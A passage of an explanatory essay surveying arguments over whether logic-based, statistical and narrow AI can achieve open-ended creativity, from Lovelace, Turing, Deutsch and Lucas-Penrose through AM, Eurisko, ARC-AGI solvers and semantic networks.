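# Arguments that logic, statistics and narrow AI cannot reach open-ended creativity, and the replies

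## What is in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess or proving a theorem. Critics from philosophy, physics, biology and computer science argue that the field's main methods cannot produce the creativity that leads people to new theories, new styles and new questions. Many of them add that giving a machine more and more separate skills would not give it general intelligence. Others, including many researchers who build AI systems, think these critics have mistaken the limits of particular machines for limits of all machines. The dispute is older than the electronic computer. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many people treat as the birth of AI, listed creativity, invention and discovery among its goals, as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden notes in *Computer Models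 of Creativity* (2009).

### Rules and statistics

Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to explicit symbols. A programmer might store two facts, that Anna is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Carla, and a rule that if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. The program matches the facts to the rule and adds a fact that nobody typed in, that Anna is a grandparent of Carla. A person wrote the rule, and anyone can inspect each step.

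Statistical AI, which in practice means machine learning, takes its behaviour from data. A simple spam filter gives every word a number, adds up the numbers for the words in an email, and rejects the email if the total passes a threshold. A training program starts with arbitrary numbers, runs the filter over thousands of emails that people have already sorted, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each mistake. If a junk message containing "prize" gets through, the program raises the numbers for "prize" and the other words in the message, without anyone writing a rule about them. Engineers call these adjustable numbers parameters. A neural network is a much larger arrangement of such weighted sums, in layers, and can have billions of parameters.

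A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe the recipe. Text comes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

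p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

In next-token prediction, training adjusts the model's parameters to give real texts, including most of what is on the web, the highest possible probability. Passages that continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" raise the probability of "Paris" in that position. To write, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

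A shorter stage of reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes whole answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores can come from human ratings, for example, or from checking whether a sum is correct. Engineers can then turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Some objections to AI creativity concern the earlier prediction stage, and others concern the scoring stage.

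### Narrow, general and open-ended

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, defines a narrow AI system as one that does only the task it was designed for, so a chess program cannot solve algebra problems. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single system that does most or all of the narrow tasks in a coordinated way, and so is fully as intelligent as a human. The critics usually use a stricter definition, under which the system must be able to handle any intellectual task a person can, including tasks nobody prepared it for. A system with a long enough list of trained skills might meet Rapaport's definition, but it would not meet the stricter one if it failed at the first task outside that list. Language models do not fit neatly into either category, narrow AI or AGI, because their makers first train them on the single task of predicting text,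 and people then use them for thousands of others.

An open-ended task has no answer known in advance and no fixed test of success, so choosing the question may be part of the work. Proving a famous conjecture meets only the first condition. Nobody has the proof beforehand, but a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof in a formal language, can establish whether an attempt succeeds. Such a program cannot be used to decide which conjectures are worth stating. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Einstein and Infeld, who thought that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it.

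### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, says that an idea, or a made thing such as a painting or a steam engine, must be new, surprising and valuable to count as creative. "New" can mean new to the person or new in history, and she thinks the first is what a theory of creativity has to explain. A twelve-year-old who has never heard of *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone mending a sleeve has had an imaginative idea, even though Shakespeare had it first.

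Boden distinguishes three ways such ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity searches within a style of thinking without changing its rules. She compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. One of her examples is AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that produces endless new drawings in a given style. Transformational creativity changes the rules. When the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring, he dropped the assumption that every organic molecule is basically a string of carbon atoms. His proposal opened up aromatic chemistry.

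Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurry. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was fundamental. Some theorists treat transformation as exploration one level up, a search through possible sets of rules. Boden resists this because exploration leaves all the starting rules alone. If transformation is just a search through a bigger space, a machine that explores well needs that larger space and a way to tell good rules from bad ones. Otherwise, better exploration may never produce transformation.

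### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The oldest form of the objection concerns the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed to run on punched cards but that nobody had built. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, wrote up Babbage's Turin lectures in French, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation with long notes of her own. In the last note, she warned that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow a piece of mathematics but could not anticipate a new truth. She did allow that it could influence science indirectly, because arranging known truths for the machine would show them to people in a new light.

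Turing (1950), who had worked out the theory of the universal computer, gave several answers. One is that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could think for themselves, which is different from having evidence that they could not. Babbage's engine was a universal digital computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could mimic any other machine that works in separate steps. If any such machine can originate something, the engine could have too.

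Another answer is that machines do surprise people. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", Turing wrote, because he seldom did enough calculation to know what to expect of them. He foresaw the retort that the surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine, and he replied that being surprised by a person's idea takes just as much of a creative act. He suspected that the objection rested on a fallacy, the assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. A programmer can know all the rules of chess, for example, without knowing the best move.

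The point about surprise shows that "the machine produces only what we already know" does not follow from "the machine does only what we order". Boden adds that Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s learned to beat Samuel, and that Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. Surprise alone is a weak defence of machine creativity, though, because dice surprise people too, and Turing blamed some of his own surprises on slipshod arithmetic.

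Turing's remarks on learning bear more directly on present AI. He suggested programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult's mind. Part of this education would use reward and punishment signals that make recent behaviour more or less likely to recur. Statistical AI resembles this plan, and Lovelace's word "order" fits it poorly because engineers specify the training procedure but could not write down most of what the trained system does. Turing illustrated the remaining doubt by comparing minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, an incoming neutron causes a brief disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough pile it sets off a reaction that keeps growing. He thought most minds are like the small pile, but in a few, one idea leads to a whole theory. He left open whether anyone could build a "supercritical" machine, and he acknowledged that the analogy was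 not an argument.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that machines cannot be creative may mean any of these:

- No computer can be creative, whatever program it runs.
- Computers can be creative, but the present methods of AI cannot make them so.
- Present methods can do it, but only at a very great cost in computing, data or human labour.

Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another. Dull stories from a chatbot have no bearing on programs that nobody has written yet. A proof that some possible program would be creative does not show that anyone is close to finding it. A single creative machine would refute the claim about all computers, even if it were very expensive to run.

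People also disagree about whether a computer could "really" be creative. Some would deny it even if the computer's music matched Beethoven's, on the grounds that the creativity belongs to the programmer, that the machine has no consciousness or values, or that art is communication between human beings. Nothing a computer produced could refute such a view. In *State of the art*, Boden (2000) agreed that computers cannot really be creative, though perhaps for different reasons from most people's, and set the matter aside as philosophical. By 2009 she was calling it a question with no clear answer. The argument over AI's methods is mostly about what computers can come up with.

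### Deutsch's argument from universality

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, argues that general AI must be possible. His argument builds on a discovery of the 1930s. Logicians had proposed several definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can compute. One used the Turing machine, an imaginary device that manipulates symbols according to a finite list of instructions. The definitions looked quite different, but they all turned out to cover the same functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*. In addition, a universal Turing machine, with the right program, can compute anything that any other Turing machine can.

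Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned this into the physical claim that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the system. In classical physics, an ordinary Turing machine cannot achieve this, because a classical object has a continuum of possible states and the machine has only countably many possible inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knows, it could simulate every real finite system. It computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, but is faster at some tasks.

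Deutsch applies the argument to minds in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argues that because brains are physical objects, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate whatever a brain does, including creative thought, in any desired detail, "provided it is given enough time and memory".

In 1985 Deutsch gave the premise the same status as the conservation of energy. No single observation could overturn it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. Nobody can yet derive it from a complete set of physical laws, because physicists have not united quantum mechanics with general relativity. But to exempt the brain, a critic must suppose that thinking relies on physics no computer can simulate, and Deutsch reports that most researchers in quantum computation find this implausible.

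The Conscious Entities blog post *Why no AGI?* raises a different objection. Purposes and meanings define vehicles and games, so no description of atoms picks out all vehicles or all games, and a perfect physical emulation might likewise miss what matters about thought. This is a fair warning against trying to derive a definition of creativity from physics, but it does less to undermine Deutsch's conclusion. An emulated mathematician who produced the same next proof as the original would do so whether or not anyone could define a proof in terms of atoms.

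The proviso about time and memory matters more in practice. An emulation that took longer than the age of the universe to finish one thought would still satisfy the principle. Universality also provides no method for finding the program.

### Where the critics stand

Deutsch accepts that last point and centres his complaint on it. He is certain that computers can be creative, but also that current methods will not make them so. In his 2012 essay he wrote that the search for AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, still held that adding more and more predetermined functions would never produce generality. He thinks these systems lack the ability to create new explanations, which neither prediction from data nor training towards a fixed goal can supply. Yet he is hopeful that a single very good idea might be enough to close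 the gap, because humans have this ability and apes lack it, so the difference must lie somewhere in the relatively few places where human and chimpanzee DNA diverge.

Landgrebe and Smith take the most sweeping position in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that nobody will ever engineer general intelligence, with any software, because mathematics cannot model a system as complex as the brain. The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps that claim. Rapaport replies that they have shown at most that current mathematics cannot do this, which would turn their thesis into one about present methods. They are less directly opposed to Deutsch than the two conclusions suggest. They agree with him that the brain obeys the laws of physics. He argues that a suitable program exists, and they argue that nobody could write it, since that would take a predictive model of the brain.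 Deutsch expects people to write it by working out what creativity is, without modelling a brain.

Franceschelli and Musolesi make a more limited complaint about present methods. They judged in April 2026 that AI agents manage combination and exploration but not transformation, because a model that samples from the learned probabilities of human text stays inside the space of ideas that the text already describes. Their argument does not rule out transformation by a model fine-tuned away from human patterns, and reinforcement learning can have that effect. They also concede that testing for transformational creativity may be an unsolvable problem, which makes their verdict hard to check.

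Boden comes closest to the claim about practical difficulty, but in 2009 she ranked the difficulties in the opposite order. She observed that programs could already alter their own rules, though it was often hard to state what would make the results valuable. She considered combination the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer. A program can pair ideas endlessly, but recognizing why sleep is like mending a sleeve requires knowledge of worry, knitting and much else, which no system of the time had. She thought building such a store of knowledge was possible in principle but extremely difficult in practice. Training on most of the web has since supplied much of it, which may be why Franceschelli and Musolesi grant that programs can achieve combination, the kind she ranked hardest.

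## Whether symbolic logic can produce new ideas

A program that reasons in formal logic needs premises, which are statements it takes as true, and rules of inference, which let it add a new statement once it has others of the right form. A derivation is a chain of such additions. Suppose the premises are:

- It is raining.
- If it is raining, the pitch is wet.
- If the pitch is wet, the match is off.

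The program has two rules. Modus ponens derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". Conjunction joins any two statements into "A and B", and may use the same statement twice. Both rules are valid, meaning that they never derive a false statement from true ones. Applying modus ponens twice to the program's premises leads to the conclusion that the match is off.

A program that applies both rules in every possible way also reaches this conclusion, in its second round, along with a great deal of rubbish:

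| Round | Statements so far |
|---|---|
| Start | 3 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 174 |
| 3 | 30,281 |
| 4 | 916,938,966 |

Nearly all of the derived statements are conjunctions such as "it is raining and it is raining". The conjunction rule pairs every statement with itself and every other statement, so the total roughly squares each time the rule is applied.

Working backwards avoids most of the waste. To show that the match is off, the program looks for a premise that ends in those words and finds one that requires "the pitch is wet". It repeats the search for that statement and reaches "it is raining", which it has already been given. But somebody must supply the goal first, and the program still faces many choices when the theorem is hard. If a proof is twenty steps long and there are ten possible steps at each point, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. A computer that tested a billion a second would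 need about 3,000 years.

Programmers therefore add heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try first. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described them as "compiled hindsight".

### What deduction adds to its premises

One objection to logic as a source of ideas is that deduction only draws out what the premises already contain. In a sense this is true by definition. An inference is valid when no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so a valid conclusion rules out only possibilities that the premises already rule out.

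People do not know everything that their beliefs exclude, so a deduction can teach them something new even though it rules out nothing that its premises left open. Turing made this point against Lovelace. Mathematicians looked for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994, although the theorem already followed from the axioms of mathematics. Alonzo Church and Turing also showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of logic, whether it follows from given premises. Some consequences are so hard to derive from their premises that finding them is a discovery by any ordinary standard.

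The objection is stronger when a new idea requires changing a premise. Kekulé's ring contradicted the assumption that organic molecules are strings, and a valid deduction from consistent premises cannot contradict any of them. Deduction could have shown him that this assumption conflicted with the evidence about benzene, but not what should replace it. For that he needed abduction, which means guessing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. However, symbolic programs can do more than deduce. A programmer can write explicit rules for guessing hypotheses or defining new concepts, and Lenat did the latter in the 1970s.

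### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers think that people can see truths that no machine could derive. In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) based this claim on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. If a formal system is strong enough for simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, then it cannot prove at least one true statement of arithmetic.

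Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then constructed a formula, usually called G, that amounts to "This formula is unprovable-in-the-system", in Lucas's wording. If the system proved G, it could check that proof by arithmetic, so it would also prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, and since G amounts to that claim, G is true.

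Lucas's argument against machines runs as follows:

1. Suppose some machine can establish exactly the mathematical truths that a certain mathematician can.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so its results are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its formula G, so the machine cannot establish G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
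5. So the machine does not match the mathematician, and the same goes for any other machine.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if this argument works, no computer could have all the cognitive abilities of a person. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and concluded that mathematical understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, Deutsch's premise about universal computers is false.

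Most logicians who have written on the argument reject it, usually at step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true. F can prove that conditional statement too, so the mathematician has not yet established anything that F cannot. To do so, he must know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If F captures everything the mathematician can establish, he cannot establish F's consistency either, so the argument begs the question by assuming that he can.

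People also do not have a good record of judging whether a formal system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Lucas thought that human inconsistencies are mere slips, which people correct when they see them, but a program can also withdraw a statement that has led to a contradiction.

Another reply is that a machine can adopt new axioms. It can add G to F, and the enlarged system then proves G in one line. As Lucas insisted, the enlarged system has a new unprovable formula, but a program can add that one too, and the next. The mathematician can outdo the program only if he knows at every stage that the latest system is consistent, and he could not establish that even for F.

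*Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, an essay on the personal website Reducing Suffering, questions step 2. A brain might work entirely by formal operations and produce the conviction that G is true without that conviction being a theorem of the system that describes those operations. Similarly, a chess program runs on a chip that does only arithmetic and logic, but its moves are not theorems of arithmetic. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program that guesses and makes mistakes from printing G and labelling it true.

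The argument would have little to do with creativity even if it succeeded. Once someone has specified F, writing down G is routine, and a program can do it. The supposed human advantage is being entitled to believe G, and neither Kekulé's ring nor any new style of painting came from that kind of entitlement.

### The frame problem and Dreyfus's regress

Logic runs into a more practical difficulty when a program has to reason about a changing world. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: after you paint an object a colour, it has that colour, and after you move it to a place, it is in that place. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they leave open whether moving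 an object changes its colour.

The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N of these axioms. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000.

The programmer wants a default assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this assumption, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If someone moves the object into a pot of paint, the program has to withdraw the conclusion that the object's colour stayed the same. Researchers therefore built "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions.

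These had problems too. In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A simple rule to assume as little change as possible allows the expected outcome, in which the victim dies, but it equally allows one in which the gun unloads itself for no reason during the wait and the victim lives. Logicians eventually found workable solutions, and the encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

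Philosophers had meanwhile taken up the broader question of how a program can determine what is relevant. A robot that stores its knowledge as sentences and takes a cup from a cupboard must update the position of the cup, but not the room temperature or the position of the teapot. Checking every stored sentence after every movement would take too long, so most symbolic programs change only the facts that the action directly concerns. The robot then has the wrong position for a spoon that was in the cup. A programmer can add a rule about spoons, but which rules matter depends on the job. A robot making tea needs to infer that it can now fill the cup, and a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to infer that the shelf is clear.

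Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, thought that giving a program rules for recognising context would lead to "a regress of contexts". A rule applies only in the right context, so the program needs another rule to recognise that context. To do so, it must pick out the relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on a still wider context.

This argument fails as a proof of impossibility, because a processor can execute an instruction without another instruction explaining how, so a chain of rules can end there. Defenders of symbolic AI also point out that people overlook spoons too, and that a reasoner with limited time has to stop somewhere. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this doesn't settle where to stop, which was the original question. In his view, anything a person knows might be relevant, just as any fact might bear on a scientific theory. A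 search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has thought to combine the two words.

Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the technical frame problem, and solving that problem did not answer them. Dreyfus's argument was stronger as a description of the field's record. Symbolic AI did well at chess and in small artificial worlds, where the programmer could list everything that might matter in advance. Having a new idea often means seeing that something nobody had listed matters. Lenat's programs are the best-known attempt to do this with rules.

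### How AM rediscovered arithmetic

Lenat built AM at Stanford in the mid-1970s to define new mathematical concepts, look for examples of them and propose conjectures. It did not prove theorems. Lenat writes in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM began with 250 heuristics and about a hundred sketchily described concepts from elementary set theory, such as union. The heuristics put small tasks on an agenda, each with reasons attached. For example, a task might be to look for generalisations of "prime number" because primes had proved so useful. AM worked on the task with the best reasons, which usually led to more tasks. It dropped new concepts that its heuristics rated as dull and gave the highest-rated ones their own full entries, so that it could build further concepts from them.

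AM reached numbers by first testing whether pairs of collections were equal. Very few were, so one of its heuristics loosened the test to check only whether two collections had the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a function f that would put collections in a standard form, such that x and y have the same length exactly when f(x) and f(y) are equal. The function it found replaces every element with the same symbol, T, so three apples and three ships both become (T T T). Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers", and operations on collections became addition and multiplication.

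Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) traces what AM did next to two general rules. When some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, the first rule defines the overlap as a new concept. AM found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, collected them, and identified the numbers they belonged to, which were the primes. The second rule restricts an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. AM restricted addition to primes, compared the sums with the even numbers, and conjectured that every even number is a sum of primes. Christian Goldbach had made essentially this conjecture in 1742. In one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of known concepts and conjectured some known theorems, including the unique factorisation of numbers into primes.

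AM followed explicit rules throughout, but it formed definitions and generalised from examples rather than deducing its ideas from the starting concepts. In Boden's terms, those ideas were new to the program but not to history. AM then stopped producing new ideas, and as Haase remarks, no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

### Why AM stalled

Part of AM's trouble was the growth in the number of possible concepts. Haase points out that rules for combining a fixed stock of concepts yield a manageable number of new ones. With 100 concepts and a rule that joins two at a time, there are 10,000 combinations. Once the new concepts can themselves be combined, the number grows exponentially with the number of rounds, much as the number of statements about the rained-off match did. AM needed good heuristics to choose which concepts to explore, but its heuristics suited the set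 theory it started from better than the number theory it reached, and it could not create new heuristics.

Haase found a more specific fault in CANONIZE. It recognised only a few simple, predefined ways of sorting lists, and the rows of Ts it produced had no structure that it could work on again. AM used CANONIZE once. AM had produced tokens that stood for numbers, and Lenat supplied the idea that they *were* numbers when he named them.

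Lenat next tried treating heuristics as another subject for the program to explore. This proved much harder than he expected, and the failure changed his view of why AM had worked. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) traces the difference between AM's success and this failure to how a program represents its concepts. AM stored them as short pieces of code in LISP, a programming language built around lists, and made new concepts by altering the code. In LISP, equality is defined roughly as follows: two lists are equal if their first elements match and the remainders of the lists are equal. Deleting the part about first elements leaves a test for equal length. Such a crude edit produces a worthwhile mathematical concept because McCarthy had designed LISP with the foundations of mathematics in mind. Heuristics had no such affinity with LISP. Each was a large piece of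 code, and similar edits nearly always produced something useless.

Some of AM's apparent inventiveness came from its LISP notation. That alone does not rule out creativity, since human mathematicians inherit good notation too. A more serious limitation is that AM could not devise another notation when the first stopped yielding results. It remained unclear how much of its success came from LISP and how much from its heuristics. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" in 1987 because nobody had run the follow-up studies that could have explained its successes and failures.

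### Eurisko

Lenat tried to fix this with Eurisko. *EURISKO* (1983) describes a new language that splits each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and properties. Changing one slot usually produced a different but meaningful heuristic. Heuristics were now concepts like any others, so the program could apply them to each other. It could also define new kinds of slot, and so change part of its own language.

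Eurisko gave every concept a score from 0 to 1,000 for its worth. In a war game about fleets of spaceships, the score for energy guns began at 500. In simulated battles, ships with enough armour were immune to energy guns and ships that carried them kept losing, so the score fell to 100. A separate score recorded how much use Eurisko had made of its *entry* for energy guns. That score fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time on analogies with other weapons and got little from them. The same episode also produced a new heuristic, that a weapon which cannot hit anything at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat notes that the advice was sound, though range was not the main problem with energy guns.

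Eurisko also had a small frame problem, which Lenat called the "half-frame problem". The reasons for a waiting task become outdated as the program learns more, so in principle it should recalculate every task's priority before choosing what to do next. Lenat observed that the priorities of waiting tasks almost never rise. Eurisko could therefore recalculate only the top task's priority, move the task down if its priority had dropped below the next one's, and repeat until a task stayed on top. This method works because the priorities change in one direction, a regularity that Dreyfus's examples lack.

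Eurisko had its best-known success in the war game. Players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, and the program's fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played before. The organisers then changed the rules, which removed most of the fleet's unusual advantages. Eurisko designed a different fleet and won again in 1982.

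This is strong evidence that a symbolic program can find valuable ideas that people have missed, but the conditions were favourable. The program could test its designs in simulated battles, and the rulebook determined which factors could matter. Mathematics has no comparable test of whether a concept is interesting. Lenat himself reports several limits. Very general methods, such as generating candidates and testing them, had rarely produced anything useful. The program's attempts to rewrite its own control code always caused bugs. Lenat, not the program, had developed the language that made heuristics easy to vary, "partly by design and partly by evolution".

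### Learned guesses and checked proofs

AM used heuristics to make guesses, which it had no way to prove. A current system for formal mathematics uses a language model to propose steps and a proof checker to test them. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The checker records that a = 2m and b = 2n, and that the proof still needs a whole number k such that a + b = 2k. The model receives this as text and writes a next step. If it writes "take k = mn", the checker returns an error because it cannot confirm that 2m + 2n = 2mn. If it writes "take k = m + n", the checker confirms the equation and the proof is complete.

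For longer proofs, the program can keep many partial proofs and extend the ones that look most promising. Engineers can also use the checker's results as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the model gets better at choosing steps. If the model narrows ten options to two at each of twenty steps, and the right one is always among them, the search shrinks from 10²⁰ sequences to about a million.

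Nobody has to trust the model in this arrangement, because a bad guess only wastes time. The model can propose an auxiliary theorem or a definition that no rule of inference would have suggested, and the checker then tests whether the proof is valid. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. The model learns from examples which steps are relevant, so no one writes rules for that. Doing without such rules avoids Dreyfus's regress, but it also concedes much of his point.

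Programmers use a similar division of labour outside mathematics. In the ARC-AGI-2 test, the solver must infer each puzzle's hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), several copies of a language model write candidate rules as short programs, test them and revise the results. This method scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in this year's contest reached 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner.

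Language models also write symbols for their own use. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, it kept compact notes on the state of each game and on what each control did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has campaigned for years for systems that combine neural networks with symbols, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was.

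### AlexNot

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), instead left out the neural network. Their system, AlexNot, attempts the same grid puzzles by searching for the program that best compresses the examples. A short rule that reproduces every output grid compresses the examples better than a long list of coloured squares or a slightly shorter rule that gets many squares wrong. AlexNot keeps a population of candidate programs, varies them and favours those that compress well. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic notions such as movement and counting guide the search. AlexNot thus performs abduction by explicit rules, and a person can read every step.

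AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. According to ARC Prize, which organises the contest, the top three entries of 2025 scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at about $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot was more than 5,000 times cheaper and scored about as well as the third-placed entry, though on a different set of puzzles. Combined with the 2025 winner, a neural system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Entries from late 2026 have scored far higher than all of these, but AlexNot's low cost is still remarkable.

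Case and Danger conclude that symbolic reasoning alone can show some "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently. They argue for hybrids with a larger symbolic part, not a return to purely symbolic AI. Lenat and Brown's diagnosis applies here too. The puzzle designers built every hidden rule from a few notions that nearly all people share, and Case and Danger gave AlexNot pattern-matchers for those notions, so small changes to its programs have a fair chance of producing a sensible rule. A task that required a different notion would be a harder test. The paper includes one case of open-ended invention, but Case and Danger call it a "cherry-picked anecdote".

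## Whether networks of linked concepts can produce new ones

Lenat's AM made new concepts by editing pieces of code. Another symbolic approach uses a semantic network, a graph whose points (nodes) stand for concepts and whose labelled links stand for the relations between them. Two facts about the same concept share a node, so a program can follow the links from one fact to the other. Such a program might find connections that nobody had noticed, and according to one theory of creativity, finding such connections is most of what creative people do.

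### Quillian's network

*Semantic Memory* (Quillian, 1966) proposed a network of this kind as a model of human memory. A trained adult looked up words in a dictionary and coded each definition by hand as a small diagram of other words. Every word in a diagram pointed to the diagram that defined it, so the definitions formed a single net with no basic concepts at the bottom. Quillian wanted the net to store a fact only if the program could not infer it from other facts. Programmers now avoid much of this redundant storage through inheritance, in which the network stores a fact about a class once and the program applies it to every member.

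Here is a toy network of six concepts, with the belief about organic molecules that Kekulé started from:

- benzene → *is a* → organic molecule
- organic molecule → *has shape* → string
- snake → *is a* → reptile
- snake → *has shape* → string
- snake → *has part* → tail

Suppose someone asks the program to compare "benzene" and "snake". It searches outward from each word in turn and tags every node it reaches with the starting word and the previous node. From "benzene" it reaches "organic molecule", and from "snake" it reaches "reptile", "string" and "tail". On its next turn from "benzene" it reaches "string", where the tag from "snake" shows that the two searches have met. The program follows the tags back and reports that benzene is an organic molecule and that both benzene and a snake have the shape of a string. Psychologists call this process spreading activation.

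The program can connect benzene to a snake, even though nobody entered a shape for benzene or a link between benzene and snakes. But the network cannot form the concept of a ring-shaped molecule. It has no "ring" node and no link that represents joining the two ends of a string. Adding a "ring" node would not help, because the search only reports existing paths, and none would run from benzene to the ring. Inheritance makes things worse by giving benzene the assumption that Kekulé had to drop, that the molecule is an open string. By his own account, he got the idea of a ring from a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail.

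Quillian's program did the same with real definitions. When it compared "plant" with "live", it printed in rough English that a plant gets food from air, and that a living being has to take in food to stay alive. Quillian counted this as an inference because it joined two separate definitions. His test networks held at most twenty words' definitions at a time, but he estimated that a network covering 850 words would yield over three and a half million short texts. A person would still have to code all 850 definitions. Quillian had spent two years trying to make a program learn new words from sentences that defined them, and concluded that this was much too difficult for the time.

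### Remote associations

The theory behind the hope came from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, who defined creative thinking in *The associative basis of the creative process* (1962) as forming new combinations of associated ideas that are useful or meet some requirement. He considered a combination more creative when its ideas were further apart. Most people who hear "table" think of "chair". Mednick thought that this link is weaker in creative people, so they get to "leg" or "food" more easily. His Remote Associates Test gives three words, such as "rat", "blue" and "cottage", and asks for a fourth that links them, in this case "cheese". A network with the right links could solve this by searching from all three words until the searches meet, but whoever wrote the question had already made sure that an answer existed.

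*Revisiting Mednick's Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies* (Benedek and Neubauer, 2013) tested the theory on 150 students, who had a minute to write down associations for each of six words. It compared the most and least creative thirds, ranked by the students' own reports and a test of unusual uses for objects. The two groups had the same common associations, with similar strengths. The creative group was just faster, producing about 16 associations a minute compared with 13. Everyone's answers become more unusual as they go on, so the faster students reached the unusual ones sooner.

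If this is right, everyday creativity does not require an unusual network. Benedek and Neubauer add that a creative person must also select associations and combine them into something meaningful. Computers can follow links far faster than any student, but speed alone does not enable them to select and combine associations in this way.

### A horse with wings

Conceptual blending programs are designed to combine existing concepts into new ones. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier and the cognitive scientist Mark Turner proposed that people blend two concepts by finding something the concepts share and then carrying selected parts of each into a new one. *PopBlends* (2021) gives the houseboat as an example.

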